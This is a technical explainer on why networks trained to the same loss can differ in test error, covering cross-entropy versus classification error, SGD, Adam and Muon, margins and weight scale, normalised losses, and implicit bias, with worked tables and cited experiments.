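# Why networks with equal training loss can differ in test error, and what the optimizer and early stopping control

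## Training loss, test error and the optimizers being compared

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to bring the network's outputs on a set of examples closer to the right answers. The optimizer is the rule that computes each step, and the training loss is the quantity the steps reduce. Users care about the test error, which is how often the network errs on examples not used in training. Training loss and test error usually improve together, but two optimizers can bring the same network to about the same training loss and different test errors. Schneider, Balles and Hennig (2019), who introduced the *DEEPOBS* suite of test problems for optimizers, wrote that researchers had seen this repeatedly. There is disagreement about why it happens and how much of the difference remains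 in a fair comparison.

### Data, loss and error

Practitioners divide their data into three parts. The optimizer fits the network to the training set. Practitioners then use the validation set to make choices about training, such as the step size or when to stop, and the test set to measure the final error. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives typical shares of about 70, 20 and 10 per cent. It allows only one use of the test set, at the very end, because a test set used repeatedly becomes a second validation set. The scheme also assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, as the *Generalization* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* explains.

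A network that classifies images outputs a probability for every possible label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability on the right label, averaged over the n examples:

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input and yᵢ its correct label. Classification error is a cruder measure, the share of examples on which a wrong label has the highest probability. Optimizers minimize cross-entropy because classification error provides no useful gradient. A tiny change to the weights changes the probabilities slightly but almost never changes the number of mistakes.

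Language models predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and their results are usually reported as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. A small change in loss makes a larger change in perplexity. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes a tuning exercise that lowered a small language model's validation loss from 3.298 to 3.263, which reduced its perplexity from about 27.1 to 26.1.

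Loss and error can move in opposite directions. Suppose a network chooses between two labels on five test examples, and someone measures it twice during training:

| Probability on the right label | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Example 2 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Example 3 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Example 4 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Example 5 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| **Average cross-entropy** | **0.63** | **0.96** |
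| **Error** | **40%** | **20%** |

The later network makes half as many mistakes but has a much worse loss. Example 5 alone accounts for the worse loss, because cross-entropy assigns a very high loss to a confident mistake.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) reports results for an image network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Between epoch 50 and epoch 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Once the network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, larger weights still lower the training loss by making every prediction more confident, but they also raise the loss on validation images it still gets wrong. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in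 a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Its test error fell from 29% to 27% during a period of training when its test loss rose. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), a language model with a billion weights was trained on the same 1.5 billion tokens 64 times. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions kept improving after its validation loss began to rise, since accuracy there depends only on whether the right option has a lower loss than the others.

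The claim that one optimizer "generalises better" is incomplete without a stated measure of generalisation. Schneider and colleagues recommend reporting loss and accuracy on both training and test data.

The generalisation gap is the difference between performance on the training data and performance on new data from the same source. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) defines the latter strictly, as the expected loss over everything the source could produce. The test set only estimates this loss, so the standard measure of the gap, test loss minus training loss, carries the noise of a finite test set. A small gap doesn't by itself mean that a network performs well, since one that guesses at random on both sets has a gap of about zero. But when two networks have equal training loss, the one with the smaller gap in loss also has the lower test loss.

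A network overfits when its results improve on the training data but get worse on new data. By that definition, the network in the table overfits in loss but not in error.

### Why many weight settings fit equally well

Suppose a model multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Its only training example has both inputs equal to 1 and a target of 2. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all fit this example exactly, as does every other pair that sums to 2. For a new example with inputs 1 and 0, these three pairs predict 2, 1 and 0, and the training data give no reason to prefer any of the three.

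In a linear model, each training example contributes one equation and each weight is one unknown, and a solvable system with more unknowns than equations has infinitely many solutions. Neural networks are not linear, but they too can have more weights than they need to fit their training data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n examples with d input values each. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that is about 102,000 weights. One of the networks they trained on those images had 1.65 million.

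The theorem also applies to the 50,000 training images and the 10,000 test images taken together, which requires about 122,000 weights. A network of that size therefore has some setting of the weights that labels every training image correctly and every test image wrongly, and another that labels all the images correctly. Both settings have zero training error, so training error can't be used to choose between them.

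Zhang and colleagues also showed that ordinary training can use this spare capacity. When they replaced the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, the network with 1.65 million weights still reached 100% training accuracy. Its test accuracy was 9.8%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. With the true labels and no measures against overfitting, the same network reached 100% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy. A plainer network with three hidden layers also reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 52.39%. That gap came from the architecture, whereas the dispute about optimizers concerns differences in test error between networks with the same architecture and training data.

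### The update rules

Write θₜ for the weights at step t and gₜ for the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Computing the gradient over the whole training set is expensive, so each step uses a small random batch of examples, and the gradient is therefore a noisy estimate. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, steps against it:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ

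The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and practitioners usually lower it on a schedule as training proceeds. Momentum adds a fraction γ of the previous step:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ + γ (θₜ − θₜ₋₁)

With γ = 0.9, a common value, a constant gradient builds up to steps ten times as long as SGD's. Gradients that change sign from batch to batch largely cancel. With γ = 0, the method is the same as SGD.

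SGD and momentum use one learning rate for all weights. Adaptive methods scale each weight's step by the history of its own gradients. AdaGrad divides the step by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients. RMSProp replaces the sum with a running average, so that old gradients fade. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, combined the running average of squares with a running average of the gradient itself:

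mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ

vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²

m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

All of this happens separately for every weight. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first, and the third line corrects this. Without the correction, the first step would be about three times too long with Kingma and Ba's default settings (η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999, ε = 10⁻⁸). With it, no weight normally moves by much more than η in a single step, however large its gradient.

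The small constant ε in Adam prevents division by zero, and most users never change it, but its value affects how Adam scales the step for each weight. If two weights have constant gradients of 1 and 0.001, SGD moves the first a thousand times as far as the second, while Adam with the default ε moves both by about η. With ε set to 1, Adam's steps become roughly 0.5η and 0.001η, a ratio of about 500. If ε is much larger still, the scaling stops having any effect, and Adam behaves like SGD with momentum once its learning rate is increased to compensate. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, therefore treat Adam with a fixed ε and Adam with a tuned ε as two different optimizers. Some of the disagreement over adaptive methods arises because experiments differ in which of the two they used.

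In *Muon*, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of scaling them one by one. The momentum that accumulates for those weights is also a matrix, and it can be broken into separate directions, each with its own strength. In practice, a few directions tend to dominate. Muon keeps the directions but brings their strengths close to the same value, which makes the update approximately orthogonal. According to *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), the purpose is to let learning proceed in the rare directions too. Muon equalizes the strengths with the Newton–Schulz iteration, a short series of matrix multiplications that runs for five rounds by default in PyTorch, according to its *Muon* reference page. The method applies only to the matrices inside the network. Jordan and colleagues use AdamW, a version of Adam described below, for the input embeddings,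 the output layer and the biases, so a model "trained with Muon" is trained with two optimizers.

### Weight decay, dropout, early stopping and LSTMs

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. AdamW, for years the standard optimizer for large language models, adds the term −ηλθₜ to Adam's update, where λ sets the strength of the decay. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units or connections during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Both methods restrain overfitting but don't make it impossible. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a network trained with both still fitted 91% of more than a million random labels.

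Early stopping keeps the weights from the point in training where validation performance was best. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the usual version, in which training stops when validation loss begins to rise. In the CIFAR-10 run above, among the epochs with available figures, choosing by validation loss would keep the weights from epoch 50, while choosing by validation error would keep those from epoch 4,000.

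An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a network that processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward. Learned gates control what enters the memory, what stays and what the network outputs. LSTMs were the leading language models before the transformer, which has direct access to all earlier tokens.

### Three ways to compare optimizers

A comparison *at equal training loss* takes two networks that fit the training data equally well and tests which does better on new data. This is the comparison that bears directly on whether optimizers reach different kinds of solution. Equal training accuracy is not enough, because the losses can still differ. In the CIFAR-10 run, training error was 0% at both epoch 2,000 and epoch 4,000, while training loss fell from 0.0001 to 0.00003. Losses logged batch by batch during training are also noisy and include the effect of dropout, so Schneider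 and colleagues measure training loss separately, on a larger sample of the training data and with dropout off.

Comparing optimizers *at equal training steps*, whatever loss each has reached, mixes training speed with generalisation. Choi and colleagues trained a transformer on a large text collection and found that Adam needed only 60% as many steps as momentum to reach a given validation loss. If both runs were stopped early, Adam would look better, though it may only be further along in training. Wen and colleagues compare only finished runs because they found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse late in a run as the learning rate falls.

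A comparison *after equal tuning effort* gives each optimizer the same tuning budget and then takes its best result. Choi and colleagues allowed a fixed number of trials for each task (10, 50 or 100), each with the same number of steps, and selected the trial with the lowest validation error. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion, another recent optimizer, and about 0.1 for AdamW, so using the same value for both would put one of them at a disadvantage. Studies with equal budgets can also differ in which settings they tune. Schneider and colleagues tuned only the learning rate, while Choi and colleagues tuned every setting, including ε, and got a different ranking on the same tasks.

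Optimizers compared after tuning may differ in training loss. One team's finding that SGD has lower test error than Adam at equal training loss and another's that Adam does at least as well after thorough tuning can therefore both be true.

### The rival explanations

One explanation for the difference in test error is that each optimizer tends towards its own kind of low-loss solution (its implicit bias), and some kinds predict new data better than others. A more sceptical explanation is that adaptive methods did worse in experiments because researchers left too many of the methods' settings at default values. Other researchers point to the noise in the gradients and the shape of the loss surface, and argue that networks generalise better when training settles where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss.

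## Experiments in which equal training loss gave different test error

A large network has some settings of its weights that fit every training image and fail on every test image, and experiments with random labels are part of the evidence that training can reach such settings. Zhang and colleagues repeated their random-label experiment on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, with the same learning-rate schedule that they used for the true labels. With no measures against overfitting, the network fitted 95.2% of the random labels, and its test accuracy was 0.11%, about the same as guessing. On CIFAR-10 they also randomised only a share of the labels. The networks still fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily as that share increased.

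*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this was a puzzle for classical theory. If training could reach only simple functions, a network trained on random labels should have high training error. But training error was low with both true and random labels, so it didn't show which networks would have high test error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a theory of generalisation must use facts about the weights, the data or the training algorithm as well as the architecture.

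But these networks learned from different labels, so we would expect their test errors to differ. To test whether networks with equal training loss can differ in test error, an experimenter has to train them on the same data.

### The same data from different starting points

In *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks*, Liao, Miranda and colleagues (2018) compared networks at nearly the same training loss, varying only the weights from which training began. They trained a five-layer network with about 189,000 weights for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 images with some labels swapped at random, then for 80 epochs with the correct labels. From the snapshots saved during training, they picked the one with a training loss closest to 0.006. They repeated this with different shares of swapped labels.

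The chosen networks all had the same architecture and optimizer settings, had nearly the same training loss, and classified every training image correctly. The more labels the team had swapped in the first stage, the higher the final test loss and test error were.

In a second experiment, Liao and colleagues used no wrong labels and drew the initial weights from normal distributions with increasing standard deviations. Networks that started with larger weights had worse test results. Both patterns also appeared on CIFAR-100.

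The snapshots could come from different epochs, so the comparison fixed training loss but not the number of steps. This was the right choice because a network that starts with bad initial weights may need longer to fit the data. The training losses matched only approximately at 0.006, but the team also ran a tighter version with a three-layer network, stopping every run within 0.0001 of a training loss of 0.0044. Test error still differed, and it was higher in runs with larger final weights.

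The differences in test performance are larger here than in normal practice because Liao and colleagues designed both interventions to magnify them. They write that ordinary runs with identical settings also differ, but usually only slightly.

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, started training from much worse weights. To get these weights, they copied each training image several times, blanked out random pixels in each copy and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network on this set until it fitted all the labels, or as many as it could, then trained it from those weights on the true labels. This table gives their results for ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy was within 0.01 percentage points of 100% in every case.

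| Training on the true labels | Test accuracy, ordinary random start | Test accuracy, start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With a penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With randomly cropped and flipped images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Changing only the starting weights changed test accuracy by 29 points with plain SGD. Across four architectures and four image datasets, the largest drop in accuracy was 40%, on CIFAR-100. Repeated runs of plain SGD from ordinary random starts differed far less, with a reported spread of about 0.2 points in the table. SGD can therefore reach bad solutions, but it rarely ends up in one this bad from an ordinary start.

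Liu and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved relative to their final size. Plain SGD moved ResNet18 by 0.95 from a random start but by only 0.21 from the bad start. That small change was enough to fit the true labels, and it kept most of what the network had learned from the random ones. With all three additions, the figure was 12.4. Part of that figure probably comes from the penalty shrinking the final weights, since the measure divides by their size.

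Liu and colleagues gave every CIFAR run the same 350 epochs and compared networks at equal training *accuracy*, so their training losses may have differed. Liao and colleagues' experiment avoids this weakness. Still, training accuracy does not predict test accuracy in Liu and colleagues' table.

Adding momentum raised test accuracy from 84.8% to 89.2% with a normal start, and from 56.0% to 89.0% with the bad start. But momentum also lengthens the steps, and all the runs used the same learning-rate schedule, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of momentum from the benefit of longer steps. Liu and colleagues accept that a very large learning rate for a few iterations might also let plain SGD recover from a bad start.

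Training on random labels does not always do harm. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks that first learned random labels and then trained on fresh images, whereas Liao's and Liu's teams used the same images in both stages. The first stage helped in some settings and hurt in others, where the later layers had become too specialised in the random task.

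### Thousands of networks at one training loss

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) studied more ordinary training, without deliberately bad starts. They trained 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, using every combination of three values for each of seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimizer). They stopped each run when its training cross-entropy reached 0.01 and discarded networks that never reached it. The remaining networks had training accuracy above 99%, but their generalisation gaps varied widely.

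The team stopped training at a fixed loss because, after a fixed number of epochs, differences in training loss could predict much of the difference in generalisation. The matching was imperfect because they estimated the loss from 100 random batches, as computing it on the whole training set at every check would have taken too much computation. The small remaining differences in training loss still correlated weakly with the generalisation gap.

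Jiang and colleagues tested common beliefs about generalisation, including three about the choice of optimizer and its settings. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when a predicted ranking is always right, −1 when it is always reversed and 0 when there is no relation. τ was 0.73 for the belief that higher learning rates give smaller generalisation gaps and 0.65 for the belief that smaller batches do. It was −0.06 for the belief that momentum gives the smallest gap, Adam a larger one and RMSProp the largest, so the three optimizers had no consistent order once training loss was equal.

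This is evidence against a general advantage for SGD with momentum, but it is not conclusive. The networks were small, and the team set Adam's ε to 0.001, which is 100,000 times the default. A larger ε makes Adam behave more like SGD with momentum, so the experiment may have compared fairly similar optimizers. The learning-rate result is harder to dismiss. It means that two runs with the same optimizer and training loss can differ predictably in test error.

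### Why the loss can hide a difference in margin

Part of the explanation is that cross-entropy depends on both how well the network separates the classes and how large its weights are. Most of the networks in these experiments use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the input to such a unit doubles its output. In a network with K layers and no added constants, multiplying every weight by a positive number c therefore multiplies every final score by cᴷ. For example, doubling all the weights of such a three-layer network makes its scores eight times as large.

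The network still predicts the same labels, but the differences between the scores grow, so it assigns more extreme probabilities. If it already classifies the training set correctly, the training loss falls.

With two classes, the loss on one example is

loss = ln(1 + e^(−ρm))

Here ρ is the scale of the network, which is the product of the sizes of its layers. The margin m is how far the right answer leads once every layer has size 1, and it is negative when the network is wrong. Only the product ρm enters the loss, so a network can make up for a small margin with large weights. Consider two networks on one training example, and then on a new example that reduces both margins by 0.2:

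| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Scale ρ | 5 | 50 |
| Margin on the training example | 1 | 0.1 |
| **Training loss** | **0.0067** | **0.0067** |
| Margin on the new example | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| **Loss on the new example** | **0.018** | **5.0** |
| Decision on the new example | right | wrong |

Both networks have a training loss of ln(1 + e⁻⁵), but B has a much smaller margin for error and makes its errors with high confidence.

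Scale also explains how test loss can rise while test error falls. Suppose a network at scale 5 classifies eight of ten test examples correctly with a margin of 1 and two wrongly with a margin of −0.2. Its error is 20% and its average loss is 0.27. More training then raises the scale to 20 and corrects one of the two mistakes, giving that example a margin of 1. The error falls to 10%, but the average loss rises to 0.40 because the loss on the remaining mistake rises from 1.3 to 4.0.

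This account fits the long CIFAR-10 run in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, where validation loss more than doubled as validation error fell. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the size of the last layer's weights doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5. The paper proves that, for linear classifiers, once gradient descent has separated the training data, the weights keep growing in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, while their direction slowly approaches the one with the largest margin. If the largest-margin direction misclassifies even one validation example, validation loss grows without limit. The paper recommends using validation error, not validation loss, to decide when to stop.

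Rescaling a network changes its loss but not its error, so the scale mechanism can't explain why the networks in Liao and colleagues' experiments differed in test error. It does explain why training loss didn't reveal the difference, since networks with good and bad margins can both reach a training loss of 0.006.

### A loss with the scale removed

As a remedy, Liao and colleagues proposed removing the scale of the weights before measuring the loss. After training, they divided each layer's weights by the layer's size (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) and recomputed the cross-entropy on both the training and test sets. The normalised network makes the same decisions as the original, so its error is unchanged.

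In the raw losses of their five-layer networks they saw no relationship between training and test loss. After normalisation there was a nearly perfect one. For a group of three-layer networks whose raw training losses ran from 0.00015 to 0.0025, the points lay along the line

normalised test loss = 0.836 × normalised training loss + 0.377

with an R² of 0.9998, where 1 would mean that the line accounts for all the variation. They found similar lines on CIFAR-100 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and with other ways of measuring a layer's size.

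Liao and colleagues argued from this that the classical bounds on the difference between training and test loss are tight for the normalised loss. Researchers had come to regard those bounds as too loose to be useful for deep networks. Liao and colleagues also argued that Zhang and colleagues' challenge to classical theory applies only to the unnormalised loss. They advised practitioners to monitor the normalised loss during training.

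The results support a weaker conclusion, because normalisation makes the scores tiny. For an MNIST network, the average top score fell from about 60.6 to 0.027. When all ten scores are close to zero, the network gives every class a probability of about one tenth, and its loss is close to ln 10, or 2.303, whatever it has learned. All the normalised losses lie near that value, and the fit's R² and average error imply that the test losses in the group had a standard deviation of only about 0.003. Liao and colleagues correctly point out that such differences are reproducible and far larger than rounding error, but a training loss and a test loss that both have to be near 2.30 will be close to each other in any case.

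A short calculation shows what the line measures. For small scores,

loss ≈ ln 10 − (score of the right class − average score of all ten classes)

The quantity in brackets is called the lead here. A network with zero lead has a loss of ln 10 (about 2.30) on both sets, so the line should pass through the point where both losses equal ln 10. The fitted line does, because it gives equal training and test losses at 0.377 / (1 − 0.836) = 2.30. The intercept therefore adds no information beyond the slope, which means that the average lead on test images in this group of networks was about 84% of the average lead on training images.

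This regularity suggests that the lead on training images, with scale removed, is related to performance on new images. It doesn't show that the generalisation gap is small in any absolute sense, because dividing the weights by twice their size would shrink the scores and the gap further without changing any decision.

When Liao and colleagues trained a network on fully random labels, its training error was zero and its test error was at chance. After they normalised the network, its training and test losses were again close together, both near ln 10, because its average lead was small on the training images and about zero on the test images. They called this result "quite surprising" but counted it as further support for the tight bound. It is better read as a warning, since a measure that assigns a small gap to a network that only memorised its training set can't explain why other networks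 predict well.

The loss also bounds the error too loosely to be useful here. When a network misclassifies an example, it gives the right label a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that example is at least ln 2. The error rate can therefore be no larger than the average loss divided by ln 2. At a loss of 2.30 this limit is about 330%, but an error rate can never exceed 100% anyway. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that the network with the lower normalised loss has the lower test error, and they rely on the roughly consistent ordering in their plots.

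That ordering was clearest among networks with very different histories. Without the networks that had begun with swapped labels, the line had nearly the same slope, 0.81, but R² fell to 0.966 and the spread of the losses was about a tenth as wide.

### What later work kept

The same group later developed the theory behind the normalised loss. *Theory III* (Banburski, Liao and colleagues, 2019) argued that gradient descent controls the complexity of a network through its normalised weights, and that for a fixed architecture the generalisation gap disappears as the number of training examples goes to infinity. This limit has little bearing on networks with more weights than examples, which are the ones in dispute. *Complexity control by gradient descent in deep networks* (Poggio, Liao and Banburski, 2020) measured the normalised gap on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images and found that it shrinks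 as the data grow, "but very slowly".

Poggio and colleagues also left the original question open. By their account, a deep network has many solutions that each maximise the margin locally, these solutions generally differ in test performance, and nobody had yet worked out which conditions lead to the best of them. *Dynamics in Deep Classifiers Trained with the Square Loss*, a later paper in this line of work, makes a weaker claim about tightness, describing its norm-based bounds as "loose but close to nonvacuous" on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. A vacuous bound permits any error.

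Other researchers also removed scale but looked at the margins themselves. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) reports that, after a correction for scale, networks with smaller generalisation gaps tend to have larger margins across their training examples. In *Distribution of Classification Margins*, Banburski, De La Torre and colleagues (2021) trained 100 networks to tell cars from birds, varying only the size of the initial weights. They sorted each network's normalised training margins into a curve, and the networks with more area under the curve had lower test error. The area depends on every training example, whereas the margin usually used in theory depends only on the example with the smallest margin.

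Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for caution about such evidence. Networks trained with random labels are not typical in practice, so a measure that ranks them correctly may fail on ordinary networks. And when an experimenter varies only one setting, that setting may change both the measure and the test error even if the two are not otherwise related. The first objection applies to Liao and colleagues' swapped labels, and the second applies to the 100 car-and-bird networks.

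In Jiang and colleagues' collection of networks, measures based on the size of the weights predicted generalisation poorly. Liao and colleagues had proposed that, at equal training loss, a larger product of the layers' weight sizes means a higher test loss. Jiang and colleagues tested a theoretical bound based on a related product, which multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch its input. The bound's correlation with the generalisation gap was −0.54, so networks with a higher bound usually generalised better. The size of the weights alone had almost no correlation with the gap (0.07). Measures of sharpness did best overall.

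A correlation in either direction does not show whether margins *cause* good test performance. To test this, Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) controlled the margins directly in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*. They used a loss function that pushes every training example to a chosen margin and reset the size of each layer's weights after every step.

In one experiment, two networks were trained on the same 500 MNIST digits with the same target margin, but the second also had to fit 1,000 digits with random labels. Their normalised margins on the 500 shared digits were very similar, yet the first network reached 81% test accuracy and the second 35%. A good margin on the training data therefore does not guarantee good predictions on test data.

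In more ordinary training, margins did affect test accuracy. Farhang and colleagues trained small networks on 1,000 correctly labelled digits and varied the size of the initial weights, the target margin or the normalised margin directly. Test accuracy changed in all three cases, and when they plotted it against the normalised margin, the three curves nearly coincided. This could explain Liao and colleagues' second experiment. Larger initial weights can lead to larger final weights, and the network can then reach the same training loss with a smaller normalised margin.

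In another experiment, Farhang and colleagues controlled for both margin and weight scale. They drew random weights repeatedly until a network classified five training images correctly. They then used a gradient-based optimizer to train a second network to give the same outputs on those images, with weights of the same size. Across 1,000 such pairs, the two methods gave different average test accuracy at some network widths, although the paired networks had nearly identical margins. Farhang and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from each method's implicit bias.

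## The view that the optimizer chooses the solution

Linear models give the clearest evidence for implicit bias, because researchers can work out exactly which solution an optimizer reaches.

### Gradient descent and the smallest weights

Suppose there are n training examples with d input values each, and d is larger than n. Write the inputs as the rows of a matrix X, the targets as a vector y and the weights as a vector w. The least-squares loss is ½‖Xw − y‖², half the sum of the squared errors, and its gradient is

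Xᵀ(Xw − y)

This is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the model's current error on it. If training starts from w = 0, every later w is therefore also a weighted sum of the training inputs. We can write it as w = Xᵀα, where α holds one coefficient per example. Infinitely many w fit the data, but only one has this form, because Xw = y becomes

XXᵀα = y

which is n equations in n unknowns. It has a single solution unless some training input is a combination of the others.

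Call the resulting weights w\*. Any other exact fit is w\* + v for some v with Xv = 0. Such a v is at right angles to every training input, and so also to w\*, which is a sum of training inputs. By Pythagoras,

‖w\* + v‖² = ‖w\*‖² + ‖v‖²

so w\* has the smallest Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) of all the exact fits. Nothing in the loss rewards small weights. They come from the update rule and the starting point.

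Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, point out that the same argument covers SGD and momentum. Both methods only add up gradients and earlier weights, so their weights also stay in the set of weighted sums. If they converge to zero loss, they converge to w\*.

The starting point matters too. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019), in *Identity Crisis*, derive the solution that gradient descent reaches from any starting weights w₀:

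w = w₀ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹(y − Xw₀)

In linear regression, gradient descent reaches the exact fit closest to the starting weights, w₀. In the earlier example with two inputs of 1 and a target of 2, it reaches (1, 1) from (0, 0) but (2, 0) from (1, −1), because training never changes the part of the weights at right angles to the training inputs. Something similar may explain why so much of the damage from Liu and colleagues' bad starting weights remained after training with plain SGD.

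### Adaptive methods and weights of equal size

Because adaptive methods rescale each weight's step separately, their updates are not sums of training inputs, and the argument above fails. Wilson and colleagues had no general formula for where these methods end up, but they proved a lemma for a special case. Let s = sign(Xᵀy), the vector that replaces each entry of Xᵀy with +1, −1 or 0. If there is a number c such that

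Xs = cy

then AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam, started from zero, all converge to w = s/c. Every non-zero weight in this solution has the same size.

To prove this, suppose the weights at some step are λs, as they are at the start with λ = 0. The predictions are then λcy, the errors are (λc − 1)y, and the gradient is (λc − 1)Xᵀy. The gradient has been a multiple of Xᵀy at every step so far, so the root of each weight's accumulated squared gradients is proportional to the size of its entry in Xᵀy. Dividing the gradient by that root leaves only the sign of each entry, up to a common factor, so the next weights are also a multiple of s. The only multiple with zero loss is s/c. The proof uses gradients over the whole training set and leaves out ε.

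### Two perfect fits to four examples

Wilson and colleagues used the lemma to build a classification problem in which adaptive methods fail. Labels are +1 or −1, and each example has three kinds of feature:

- One feature equals the label.
- Two features always equal 1.
- Some features are private to the example: they equal 1 there and 0 in every other example. A positive example has one private feature and a negative example has five.

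Only the first feature helps predict the label of a new example. The constants carry no information about the label, and that example's private features never appeared in training, so their weights are still zero.

Take three positive training examples and one negative. To find the gradient-descent solution we need XXᵀ, which holds the products between examples. A positive example multiplied by itself gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the negative one gives 1 + 2 + 5 = 8. Two different positives give 1 + 2 = 3, and a positive with the negative gives −1 + 2 = 1. The three positives are interchangeable, so they share one coefficient α₊, and the system shrinks to two equations:

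10α₊ + α₋ = 1

3α₊ + 8α₋ = −1

The solution is α₊ = 9/77 and α₋ = −13/77. The weight on the label feature is 3α₊ − α₋ = 40/77, and the weight on each constant is 3α₊ + α₋ = 14/77.

The entries of Xᵀy are 4 for the label feature, 2 for each constant feature, 1 for each positive example's private feature and −1 for each of the negative example's five private features. Multiplying each example's features by the signs of these entries and summing gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 for a positive example and −1 + 2 − 5 = −4 for the negative one. The lemma therefore applies to the adaptive methods with c = 4.

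| | Gradient descent | Adaptive methods |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the label feature | 40/77 | 1/4 |
| Weight on each constant | 14/77 | 1/4 |
| Weight on a positive example's private feature | 9/77 | 1/4 |
| Weight on each of the negative example's private features | −13/77 | −1/4 |
| Score on the training examples | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |
| **Score on a new positive** | **68/77** | **3/4** |
| **Score on a new negative** | **−12/77** | **+1/4** |

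Both solutions have zero training loss. Gradient descent classifies every new example correctly, while the adaptive methods label every new example positive. The adaptive methods' test error is therefore the share of negatives in the population, which can be close to one half because the construction only needs more positives than negatives in the training set.

Wilson and colleagues' general formula for the gradient-descent solution contains an error. The second equation has 3n₋ + 3 as the coefficient of α₋, where n₋ is the number of negative examples, but their features give 3n₋ + 5. Correcting this strengthens their result. They state that gradient descent makes no errors if there are more than a third as many positives as negatives, but with the right coefficient one training example of each class is enough.

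The first gradient shows why the methods reach different solutions. A feature that points the same way in many examples has a large gradient, so gradient descent initially moves the label weight four times as far as a private weight. The adaptive methods move both weights by the same amount, and so rely heavily on the private features to fit the training set. More data doesn't correct the adaptive methods' error. With 60 positives and 40 negatives, they still score a new negative at +0.25, while gradient descent scores it at −0.94.

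This comparison holds the model, the data, the starting weights and the training loss equal, so it proves that the choice of optimizer alone can decide test error. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Wilson and colleagues built the data to produce this result. They argue that real data often have the same mix of a few frequent, useful features and many rare ones that seem to predict the label in a small sample. Their experiments with image and language networks also favoured SGD, but those results depend on tuning as well.

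### From exact fits to margins

Cross-entropy has no exact fit for the weights to converge to, so they keep growing, and the solution is the direction they take. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* proved that, for a linear classifier trained by gradient descent, this is the direction with the largest margin. That margin depends on how one measures the size of the weights, and other optimizers correspond to other measures.

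| Optimizer | Measure of size | Direction of a step |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean norm | The gradient |
| Adam without ε | Max-norm, the size of the largest single weight | Roughly the sign of the gradient |
| Muon with exact orthogonalisation | Spectral norm, the most that a weight matrix can stretch an input | The gradient matrix with all its strengths made equal |

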